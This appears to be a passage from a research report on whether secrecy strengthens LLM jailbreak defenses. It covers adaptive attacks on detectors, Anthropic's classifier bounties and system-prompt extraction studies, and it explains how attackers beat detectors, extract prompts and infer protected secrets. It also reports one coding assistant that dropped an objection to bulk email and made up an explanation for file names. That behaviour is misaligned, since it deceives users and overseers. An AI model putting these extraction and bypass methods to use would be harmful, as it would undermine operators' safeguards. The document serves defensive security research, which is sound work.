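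The cost of an attack affects how many people will carry it out. An operator deciding whether to release a model would like to know whether a jailbreak costs ten dollars or a million, and a test that reports only whether attacks eventually succeed does not show this. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats an attacker's knowledge, constraints and required computation as separate matters. It argues that unconstrained attackers can usually get past any defense, and so are more useful for sanity checks than as realistic opponents. Carlini and colleagues, who insist on testing against attackers who know the defense, also say that testers have to put reasonable limits on what an attacker can do.

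The objection is weaker for many of the results in the table, because those attacks required few resources. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. The trained attacker needed much more computation, though, and the competition needed hundreds of people.

A leak can inform every attacker at once, but each attacker who runs his own search still needs the computing power for it. A good test would therefore give the attacker full knowledge from the start and report the success rate at several compute budgets. Published tests rarely let readers compare defenses this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate model safety, does not rank jailbreak defenses because their designers tested them against attackers with different access and budgets.

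### Informed tests that were too weak

Testing a defense against attackers who know how it works can still overstate its strength if their attacks are poor. *JBShield* (2025) describes a defense that checks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for the typical effect of a jailbreak, and treats a request as a jailbreak only if both are above a threshold. Across nine attacks and five models, JBShield lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Its designers also tried three attacks that took both signals into account. None worked on Llama 3, and the highest success rate on any of the models was 18%.

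In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked JBShield again on Llama 3. They could not repeat the designers' tests against attackers who knew the defense, because the original article did not describe the attacks in detail and they found no public code. Their own attacker knew the model's weights and everything about the defense, including its thresholds and the examples the designers used to set it up. The attacker could add text to a request but not change the model, and had at most 600 optimization steps per request.

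An attack that targeted the model's tendency to refuse but ignored the detector succeeded between 1% and 6% of the time. When Derya and Sunar adapted the attack to the detector as well, it succeeded between 41% and 53% of the time, depending on the settings. Against the full system, which also alters the model's internal activity when it detects a signal, the highest success rate was 31%. These percentages exclude requests for which the program found no candidate attack. If all 100 requests are counted, the 53% falls to 47%.

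This comparison is a fairly clean measure of how much the defense depended on attackers' ignorance of it, because both attackers had the model's weights and the same budget and differed mainly in whether they used what they knew about the detector. In the formula above, u is about 6% and v is about 53%, so if one attacker in five knew the defense, the overall rate would be about 16%. These figures don't apply to ordinary customers, who lack the weights.

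The weakness was in JBShield's design. It raises the alarm only when both signals are high, so an attacker has to suppress only one. Derya and Sunar also set up the detector again with different numbers of examples, which changed its thresholds and the patterns it looked for. New attacks on these versions succeeded 44% to 64% of the time. They did not test whether an attack developed on one version would work on another. An operator would need to know this before treating the thresholds and patterns as a replaceable secret.

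Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It checks the model's activity at three depths in the network and at the last five positions in the text, and flags any request whose overall pattern is unlike that of ordinary requests, harmless or harmful. To succeed, an attacker must suppress the model's refusal while keeping the pattern normal, and these aims conflict. RTV detected all 164 attacks they had made against JBShield. Their best attack designed with full knowledge of RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps.

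RTV is a clear improvement against this kind of attack, but 7% is not an upper limit. RTV caught only 58% of the jailbreaks that a language model wrote with the PAIR method, while JBShield caught 77%. It was also worse at catching two other common kinds of jailbreak. An attacker who knew this could use PAIR instead of trying to defeat RTV's measurements directly. All the tests used a single model, and the same researchers designed the defense and attacked it.

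In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google used adaptive attacks "to avoid security through obscurity". They tested eight defenses for Gemini 2.0 with three automated attacks designed to make the model reveal a user's passport number through a calendar entry. They first tested the defended model with attacks developed against the undefended one, then developed new attacks directly against the defended model.

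The attack developed against the defense did at least as well as the one developed without it in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses did not make the model much safer but did make its responses a poor guide for improving an attack. In theory an informed attacker can do anything an uninformed one can, but a particular attack program may not find the best attack. Testers should therefore try both kinds of attack and count whichever works better.

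These attackers learned about the defenses mainly by trying to get past them. They could do this without a description of the design, using only the system's responses and, for two of the three attacks, some of its internal probabilities. A test of this kind gives the attacker some knowledge of the defense but may miss weaknesses that someone would notice from reading the design.

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5. One, based on TAP, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises the attack, succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario and 53.6% in an email scenario. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.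 The 18% and the 94.6% come from different test sets, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of that overestimate.

The training did help against some attacks. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of one that adds random text fell from 98.6% to 0%. A simple warning not to reveal private information, given after the model had read the untrusted text, also worked well. It limited the adapted TAP attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning can interfere when users want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

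Attackers who know a defense do not always beat it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which uses fixed rules outside the model to decide which actions an agent may take. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed for the defense succeeded 2.6% of the time. The informed attack did worse than the standard one, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and one hand-written attack template, and present the result as a single data point. Still, a rule that forbids an action does not have to recognize harmful text, which is some reason to expect it to depend less on what the attacker knows.

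Using an informed attacker also does not expose every mistake in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an error that a stronger attack would not have revealed, in which a test gives the defense the wrong text to read. With the same attack, prompts and judge, one defense appeared to help significantly in three of four cases or in none, depending on which text the testers gave it.

### Results from attackers who did not know

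Some recent papers on jailbreak defenses routinely report attacks by people who know the defense. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports an average rejection rate of 85% for attacks developed against the defended model. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports very mixed results for white-box attacks on five models. The defense cut the success rate of one attack on Mistral from 76% to 2%, but it cut the rate of another attack on Qwen 1.5 only from 90% to 86%. These results are less impressive than the near-zero attack success rates in earlier papers, but they are more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the defense.

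In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested their defense only against attackers who did not know how it worked, and they say so clearly. Before the model reads the user's text, the defense, published in September, inserts punctuation marks at positions set by a fixed rule. Like SmoothLLM, it relies on small changes to the text to disrupt jailbreaks while leaving ordinary questions readable. They found the rule with a program that tried many variations and repeatedly combined and altered the best ones.

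Reš and colleagues distinguish three attackers. A defense-unaware attacker does not know that a defense exists. A defense-aware attacker knows that something alters the prompt, but does not know the rule. A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can adjust jailbreaks to it. The researchers tested the defense-unaware attacker, using 22 existing kinds of jailbreak on 33 open models, and do not claim robustness against the rule-aware one.

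A judge model scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance with the harmful request). The defense lowered the average score from 6.65 to 4.48 and the share of answers scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%. On harmless questions, where a high score is good, the average fell only from 8.62 to 8.35.

By these numbers, added punctuation disrupts many existing jailbreaks and causes little trouble for people asking short, simple questions. This defense is useful against someone who copies a jailbreak from a website, although more than a quarter of the answers were still seriously harmful. The numbers can be used to estimate u in the formula, but not v.

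There are reasons to expect v to be much higher. An automatic search produced one of the jailbreaks that held up best against the defense, and an informed attacker could run such a search again with the punctuation in place. Reš and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten similar defenses, mostly with success rates above 95%. They also print the rule in their article, so an operator who adopted it unchanged would have to expect attackers to know it from the first day.

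An operator could instead generate a new rule and keep it secret. The rule would then serve as a key, and the defense-aware attacker would correspond to Kerckhoffs's enemy. Reš and colleagues consider such an attacker realistic but did not test one separately. Replacing the rule would also take a lot of computation. Their program tried 50 candidate rules on 230 prompts in each of 105 rounds, which required about 1.2 million answers from the model and as many verdicts from the judge. Their experiments do not show whether a jailbreak adjusted to one rule would fail against the next.

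### Typical attackers and worst cases

Someone can accept all three premises and still object that worst-case results do not predict how much harm a defense will prevent. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot may have neither inside knowledge nor much patience, and there is some evidence on whether this is true. If it is, an operator who considers only informed attackers may choose the wrong defense. Suppose one defense, like JBShield's detector, lets through 6% of attacks by uninformed people and 53% of attacks by informed ones, while another lets through 30% of attacks by either group. A worst-case test favors the second, but the first lets fewer attacks through overall if no more than about half of the attackers know how it works.

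The size of this advantage depends on q, which the operator cannot observe. It may be near zero for a year and then near one the day after somebody publishes the design with a working attack. The average also matters less when a single success could do great damage, as with help with building a biological weapon. In that case, the operator has to worry about the most capable attacker, who is also the most likely to have learned about the defense.

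Worst-case results can also go out of date if someone finds a better attack, as Derya and Sunar did against JBShield, or if a new version of the model behaves differently. But a leak does not affect them, because the testers already had the leaked information. A leak can suddenly make a success rate measured with uninformed attackers worthless, without the operator noticing.

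## The argument that secrecy buys time

A secret that will eventually leak can still be worth keeping if its owner uses the extra time well. The officers who thought Kerckhoffs too strict made a similar argument when they said that a cipher need only hold for the few hours in which an order matters. For chatbots, the argument is that most attackers have little skill, patience or money, and that they have to work harder when they don't know how a defense works. On this view, an operator who finds and repairs breaches quickly only needs each repaired defense to hold long enough before the next breach.

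Secrecy stops only some attackers. Suppose a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find for someone who knows the defense's design and 60 hours for someone who doesn't. Secrecy stops attackers who would give up between 30 and 60 hours. It only delays those willing to work longer, and it makes no difference to those who would quit before 30 hours, since they fail either way.

### Swire's model of when hiding helps

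Peter Swire, an American law professor and former privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, tried to explain why computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. His 2004 model, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers publish because they assume disclosure helps attackers little and defenders a lot, while an army keeps quiet because it assumes the reverse. Swire also covers disclosure that helps both sides, which he calls information sharing, and disclosure that helps neither much because the facts are already in the public domain.

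Swire argues that the two groups differ mainly because they face different kinds of attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he gets out, or his friends hear the crash, the next visitors walk around it. The owner can dig several pits, or fill in old ones and dig new ones in unpredictable places, so that every visit is like the first. By contrast, a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there.

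The value of hiding a defense therefore depends on how well the defense works against a first attack, how many attacks people can try, how much they learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defense between attacks. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) calls the model semi-mathematical because it rates such factors as high or low without giving numbers. Swire agreed, in a comment on Shostack's blog, that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn. The scores below, for a language model that runs on a company's own servers, are also judgments.

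| Factor | Secrecy helps more when | Situation of a hosted language model | Favors secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | surprise does much of the work | A classifier blocks many first attempts, but mostly because it recognizes them | A little |
| Number of attacks | attackers get few tries | Tries are cheap unless the operator limits them | No |
| Learning | a failed attack teaches little | Users usually notice a block, but may not notice monitoring | Partly |
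| Sharing | attackers work alone | People trade jailbreaks online | No |
| Changing the defense | the defender can change it before the next attack | One company can change the safeguard for all its users | Yes |

How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends on the safeguard. When a classifier blocks an answer, the attacker knows at once and can try a different wording. Batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, reveals less. A user may send requests for weeks without knowing whether they form such a pattern, and when the company closes his account, he still has to guess which requests led to it. Keeping monitoring rules secret should therefore help for longer than keeping a classifier's design secret.

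How much an attacker learns from each attempt also depends on what he wants. A hacker can run the program the model wrote and see whether it works. Someone who has obtained instructions for a chemical weapon can check them only by following them, which is slow and dangerous, so he may not know whether his jailbreak produced a correct answer.

There is plenty of evidence that people share jailbreaks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes offers of jailbreaks for Claude models on a Telegram channel. It also quotes a Russian-language forum user who claimed, one day after Anthropic released Fable 5, that he had extracted and bypassed its system prompt. People who post such claims have reasons to exaggerate, so the posts are better evidence of a market for jailbreaks than of the jailbreaks' quality.

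The clearest argument for secrecy is that defenders can change the defense. In Swire's model, disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users have to protect themselves and nobody can make them all adopt a repair, as with software that people install on their own computers. A company that hosts a model is more like the army base that can move its pits, because it can install a new classifier for all users without announcing it. But a classifier's mistakes are harder to remove than a pit is to move, since many of them may survive retraining on similar examples.

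Research on ordinary software supports the claim that limiting disclosure delays attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. These disclosures concerned specific flaws, though, which help an attacker more than a general description of a defense does.

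### How long Anthropic's classifiers held

Anthropic has run the largest published tests of how long a jailbreak defense holds up. Its Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted and forbidden. A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty program in which 183 active participants attacked a first version of the classifiers for two months, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version was far too strict for a real product,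 because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a more practical version, which was meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

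These participants knew a great deal about the defense. Anthropic had announced that one classifier checked the input and another the output, and had explained how it trained them. The accompanying paper described the training method and how Anthropic set thresholds, and included a full example of a constitution for chemical weapons. Participants also had the eight questions and feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough to count. They did not have the weights, the training examples or the classifiers' scores. Sharma and colleagues also say they left out certain details "to preserve system security".

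The five-day delay is therefore weak evidence of the value of hiding a design, because Anthropic had already published most of it. To measure that value, Anthropic would have had to run the same test with a second group that knew less. The test is better evidence of how hard it is to beat the classifiers with a rough knowledge of how they work and only black-box access.

A rate is also hard to estimate from a single success. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval from one find in 3,700 hours runs from about 660 to about 146,000 hours per find. One person working full-time would need nearly two years to put in 3,700 hours, but the crowd did it in a week. Real attackers who together spent 50 hours a day would take 74 days.

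Anthropic gives two reasons why a real attacker would have had a harder time. The attacker would have no grader to confirm success, and the company could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the defense. It left the classifiers unchanged during the test. These are good reasons, but a company can withhold feedback, monitor users and repair its defense even if the design is public.

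Anthropic's next system, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three earlier designs, all of which people had attacked for bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions in detail |
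|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, but the one person who found a high-risk vulnerability reported needing 30 hours. On the oldest system, the four attacks that made it answer everything took their finders 27 hours on average, and the one on the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. These individual times are much shorter than the 3,700 hours of the public test because they count only the successful person's own work. For a talented attacker, the delay may therefore be a few days or weeks of work.

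The newest system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but it also faced the fewest queries. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing no more than one. The lack of a complete success is even weaker evidence, since that would happen about a third of the time at the old rate. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the prizes in the meantime. The new system may well be stronger, given its design, but the bounty results alone do not establish that.

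Bounties also do not attract every kind of attacker. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. An automated attack later defeated Anthropic's classifiers too.

### What criminals did without knowing the design

The people in these tests were volunteers trying to win a prize. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) covers real criminals. Talos, a research group at the network company Cisco, collected logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on the criminals' computers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the criminals mostly used closed models, whose operators can keep their safeguards secret.

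Talos found that most of the time the user claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model complied. Other users said their work was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty, or split it into parts that looked harmless separately. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or tricks.

A man with little knowledge of programming asked a model for a tool to flood websites with traffic, saying he was testing the protection of his own network. The model built the basic program and began to object only when his later requests made it clear that he was using other people's devices. He seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

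Another user was building a system for sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model described his plan as close to phishing and did not change its answer while he argued about the law. After he claimed that the recipients were former users of his website, the model withdrew its objection and made up an explanation for file names that contradicted this claim.

Hiding the details probably would not have hindered these people, because they did not ask how the safeguards worked and nothing they did depended on a threshold, a system prompt or the choice of classifier. An attacker who succeeds in the first five minutes gains nothing from reading the design. The logs support the idea that many attackers make little effort, but they are also evidence against the conclusion that secrecy will stop them. A model that did not accept unverified claims would have stopped them.

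Skill did affect what they achieved afterwards. Novices ended up with programs that worked poorly and that they could not improve, while experts built effective systems for breaking into computers. In one case, a user whose model refused switched to an uncensored one. Keeping one company's safeguards secret cannot delay someone who has another model that will comply.

Talos's collection is not a random sample, because it comes from people careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them. The article also does not give the share of requests that models refused. The requests concerned computer security, where safeguards have to let a lot through because the same question may come from a criminal or from someone paid to protect a network. Anthropic's weapons classifiers were much harder to beat, and hundreds of motivated people needed days to do it. Secrecy is more useful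 to a defense of that kind, because attackers have to work to beat it and a lack of information can make that work take longer.

### Delay and repair

How much delay is worth depends on what the operator does with it. Suppose attackers need T days on average to find a working jailbreak, and the operator then needs R days to notice it and repair the defense, after which the search begins again. Each cycle lasts T + R days, and the jailbreak works for R of them. The share of time during which the system is exposed is therefore

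R/(T + R).

If attackers take 60 days to find each jailbreak and defenders take 10 days to fix it, the system is exposed 14% of the time. If the design leaks and attackers then need only 30 days, exposure rises to 25%. In this example, keeping the design secret reduces exposure by more than two fifths.

The table gives the exposure for other repair times. The last column is the reduction that the operator owes to secrecy, in percentage points.

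| Days to notice and repair | Exposure, design secret (T = 60) | Exposure, design known (T = 30) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 14% | 25% | 11 |
| 60 | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 300 | 83% | 91% | 8 |

The argument that secrecy buys time assumes quick repair, but secrecy removes the most exposure, in absolute terms, when repair takes about as long as the attacker's search for a breach. An operator that repairs breaches within a day has little exposure for secrecy to remove, and one that takes most of a year is exposed nearly all the time even if the design is secret.

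Noticing the breach may take much longer than repairing it. When Swire presented his paper to a mailing list of security specialists, Aitel (2004), of the company Immunity, objected that computer break-ins differ from physical ones in this way. People know whether somebody stole their chair today but may not know whether somebody hacked their computer. Jailbreaks have the same problem, because a jailbreak works when the classifier raises no alarm. If a repair takes 10 days but the operator takes 50 days to notice the breach, R is 60 and the system is exposed half the time, even if its design is secret.

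Some breaches also need more than a small repair. Anthropic can add rules to a constitution and retrain a classifier, but it needed a new design, the exchange classifier, to deal with some attacks.

Attackers get a working jailbreak sooner if they share what they find. Suppose ten groups of attackers each need 60 days on average to find one and have the same chance of success every day. If they keep their jailbreaks to themselves, each group has a working one 14% of the time. If they share, everyone can use the first one found, which takes 6 days on average, and exposure rises to about 63% of the time, or 10 of every 16 days. If they also know the design, exposure rises to 77%. Sharing can also help the operator, who can read the forums where attackers post. If that let the operator notice and repair a breach within two days, exposure with ten sharing groups and a secret design would fall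 to 25%.

All these figures weight every day of exposure equally, but most of the harm from a universal jailbreak may come in the first hour. An attacker who has his questions ready can collect the answers before the operator repairs the classifier, and instructions for a weapon are still dangerous after the repair. Kerckhoffs made a similar point when he told the officers that some messages stay important for much longer than a few hours.

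For such an attacker, the number of breaches is a better measure than the share of time. With T = 60 and R = 10 there are about 5 breaches a year, and with T = 30 there are about 9. Repairing them in one day instead of ten slightly increases the number, because the attackers start their next search sooner. Delay therefore matters more here than quick repair, which favors secrecy where the stakes are highest. But five breaches a year may be far too many for a model that could help with a biological weapon. Its operator would need a defense that takes much longer to beat, and secrecy alone probably won't provide one.

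### Objections from security engineers

Schneier (2003) warns in *Internet Shield* that secrecy usually contributes to a false sense of security. This warning applies to the calculation above because the operator does not know T. If a year passes without a reported jailbreak, nobody may have found one, or somebody may have found one and kept quiet. An operator that trusts its secret will be tempted to believe the first explanation and spend less on looking for breaches, which makes R longer. Tests by people who are told the secret in confidence are a partial remedy.

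In another essay, *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier accepts part of the case for secrecy. He grants that the US government's secrecy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, hides weaknesses from terrorists, especially "dumb" ones who could not work them out for themselves. But he objects that citizens cannot evaluate the countermeasures either. Chatbot users and people whom a jailbreak might harm are in much the same position if the company reveals nothing about its safeguards.

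In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) make the stronger claim that hiding weaknesses makes repair less likely and attacks more likely. The paper was a short draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired without becoming one. Bellovin and Bush argue that hackers gain status by revealing flaws to each other, so knowledge of the flaws spreads quickly among them. When security professionals withhold the same information, their colleagues lose the chance to find a solution. The paper cites weaknesses in the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Attackers could know about the problem long before most defenders did, and this probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection.

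In the terms used above, Bellovin and Bush argue that secrecy lengthens the repair time R as well as the search time T. If secrecy doubles the search from 30 to 60 days but also doubles the repair from 10 to 20, exposure stays at 25% and the operator gains nothing by that measure.

Bellovin and Bush's argument, however, is about hiding known flaws, and a classifier's design is not a flaw. In a later letter, Bellovin allows designers to keep a system secret as one more hurdle, which is consistent with that argument. Bellovin and Bush also approve of giving a manufacturer a short early warning before anyone makes a flaw public, so that it can prepare and test a repair. Secrecy buys time in that case, but only for a limited period and while someone is working on the repair.

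A company that hides a design loses less useful scrutiny if outsiders can find flaws without it. During the first bounty program, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the text, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) afterward. Participants uncovered this with a description of the architecture and ordinary access to the system, without needing the weights. A company can therefore get some of the benefit of scrutiny without full disclosure, though it still has to decide how much to tell and to whom.

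Another objection is that nobody can restore a secret once it is out. In the example, the attackers' search time then stays at 30 days unless the operator builds a new defense. But exposure in the formula depends only on the ratio of R to T, so the operator can also return to 14% by halving its repair time from 10 days to 5. Attackers cannot undo this benefit by learning the repair time. However, the number of breaches rises from about 5 a year to about 10, and for the most dangerous requests, faster repair cannot replace a defense that is hard to beat.

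## How hidden system prompts and filter rules are inferred from answers

How long a secret delays attackers depends partly on how quickly they can work it out themselves. A company can keep a classifier's files private, but customers who use the chatbot still see how it behaves, and each answer or refusal is evidence about the rules that produced it.

### What an answer reveals

If a chatbot could only comply or refuse, each reply would provide at most one bit of information. An attacker would then need at least 10 replies to identify one of 1,000 equally likely defense designs, because nine replies can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512. Ten are enough only if each request splits the remaining designs roughly in half. If 99% of the designs would refuse a request, the reply provides 0.08 bits on average, and if all of them would refuse, it provides none. Real refusals often include more information,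 such as the name of a forbidden topic.

Attackers can try to recover the operator's exact wording of a system prompt, the policy a filter applies, or the filter's exact decisions near its boundary. The policy is which kinds of request the filter blocks and which exceptions it makes. The boundary separates texts that the filter only just blocks from those it only just lets through. An attacker who knows the policy can predict roughly which requests a classifier will score above its threshold, but one with a harmful request also wants to know whether a particular wording scores just below it.

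The policy is usually the easiest part to recover. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, warns that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the application. Nobody can completely recover the boundary between the texts a filter allows and those it blocks. A filter could sort M texts in 2ᴹ ways, and an attacker who sends Q of them sees only Q decisions. He has to guess the others from how closely those texts resemble the ones he sent.

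Even a model that refuses to discuss a secret may reveal it in other answers. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests. The researchers then gave them harmless tasks, such as listing numbers, and trained a small language model to guess the secret from their answers. It recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus.

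Fairoze and colleagues think this works because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. They measure the avoidance as

suppression = 1 − P(secret)/P(chance),

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers the model writes, and P(chance) is how often it would appear if the model chose evenly. For two-digit numbers, P(chance) is 1 in 100. Opus had a suppression of 0.63, so it wrote the protected number only 37% as often as chance would predict, and over many lists the gap becomes visible.

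The attacker has to know the secret's length, and two of the eight models leaked nothing about secrets of four digits or more. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover ordinary prose, which has no short list of possible values. Their experiment therefore shows more about the risk to passwords and account numbers than about the risk to a page of instructions.

### How often models give up their prompts

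The largest recent test of prompt secrecy covers 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and instructed the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the model to disclose the code. A model failed if the exact code appeared in even one answer. The researchers could not test 17 of the models. Of the remaining 346, 296 (86%) failed and 50 passed.

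A single prepared message got the code from 116 models. The newest models from the leading companies, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, all kept it secret. In about 2,700 further conversations, most of them with models that had not revealed their code until then, the agent obtained only one more code. Newer models did not always do better than older ones, however. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed their codes, although GPT-5 did not.

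A model fails the test if it discloses the code even once, so the test measures what a persistent attacker can get, not how often a casual attempt works. The code also had no meaning, and a model might protect something labeled as a customer's password differently. Serpa and colleagues stress that a leak is not a jailbreak. A model that reveals a harmless code may still refuse to help with a weapon.

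A 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, found that 92.2% were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an even higher rate in *Just Ask*. Their automated agent had up to 20 attempts on each of 41 commercial models, and they count all 41 as successes. But their test of success is much looser. They scored how similar in meaning the texts a model produced in different attempts were, with 1 for identical texts, and counted an average of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction. When they graded the results by quality, only one (2%), from Grok, contained the prompt's actual text. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and the remaining 68% had little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

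That last group is weak evidence of extraction, because a model could describe itself in those terms from its training alone. The 31% with detailed rules or actual text is more useful, because such rules may give an attacker the policy even without the exact wording. The 2026 paper *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* tested 46 protected prompts on seven families of models by asking the models to put their instructions into other formats. The most effective formats often had leakage rates above 90%. Here too, models that did not disclose everything often revealed some of their policies or the structure of the prompt.

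### Telling the model to keep the secret

Telling a model not to reveal its prompt is not enough to keep the prompt secret. All 296 models that failed the test with the 16-character code had such an instruction. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the instruction helps by giving four models known prompts and scoring how similar the recovered text was to the original. They compared no protection, a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and a long warning that described the known extraction methods.

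| Model | No protection | Simple instruction | Long warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the average by 6% and the long warning by 18%. A score of 59% or 72% does not mean that the attacker recovered that share of the words. Two prompts for similar assistants will resemble each other anyway, so without the score of a well-informed guess for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the attacker learned in the last column.

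In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long instructions hold against an attacker that learns from its failures. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells checks on such defenses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, played both attacker and defender, and the attacker made ten attempts per round to obtain three credentials. An instruction never to reveal them held until round 49, while security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt held until round 277. Each of these defenses had only one extended run, so the exact order could be partly luck, but every defense that relied on the model eventually failed.

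The exception was a filter outside the model that blocked any answer containing pieces of the prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations with this filter. But they counted a leak only if an answer contained a credential, the assistant's name or seven consecutive words of the prompt verbatim. The filter performs nearly the same check, so a paraphrase would have escaped both. Such a filter works well for passwords, which are useless if one character is wrong, but less well for policies, which are just as useful to an attacker when paraphrased.

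A more strongly worded confidentiality instruction can make a secret easier to infer. When Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a terse instruction to protect a number, their decoder got 5% of the digits right, no better than guessing. With a long, emphatic confidentiality policy, it got 64% right. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

### How researchers know that a prompt is genuine

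A language model asked for its hidden instructions can make some up, so researchers need a way to check what they recover. The cleanest way is to put a random code in the system prompt and see whether the model reveals it. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes of 16 letters and digits, too many to guess, so a model that produces the right one must have disclosed it. This check works only on prompts that the researchers wrote.

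To check a system prompt extracted from a commercial product, researchers need a copy from another source. xAI publishes the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and the version that Zheng and colleagues extracted had a similarity of 0.89 to it. The prompt they extracted from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had a similarity of 0.94 to one that other people had recovered by taking the program apart. Claude Code runs on customers' computers, so customers hold part of its design, as Kerckhoffs's officers held their code tables.

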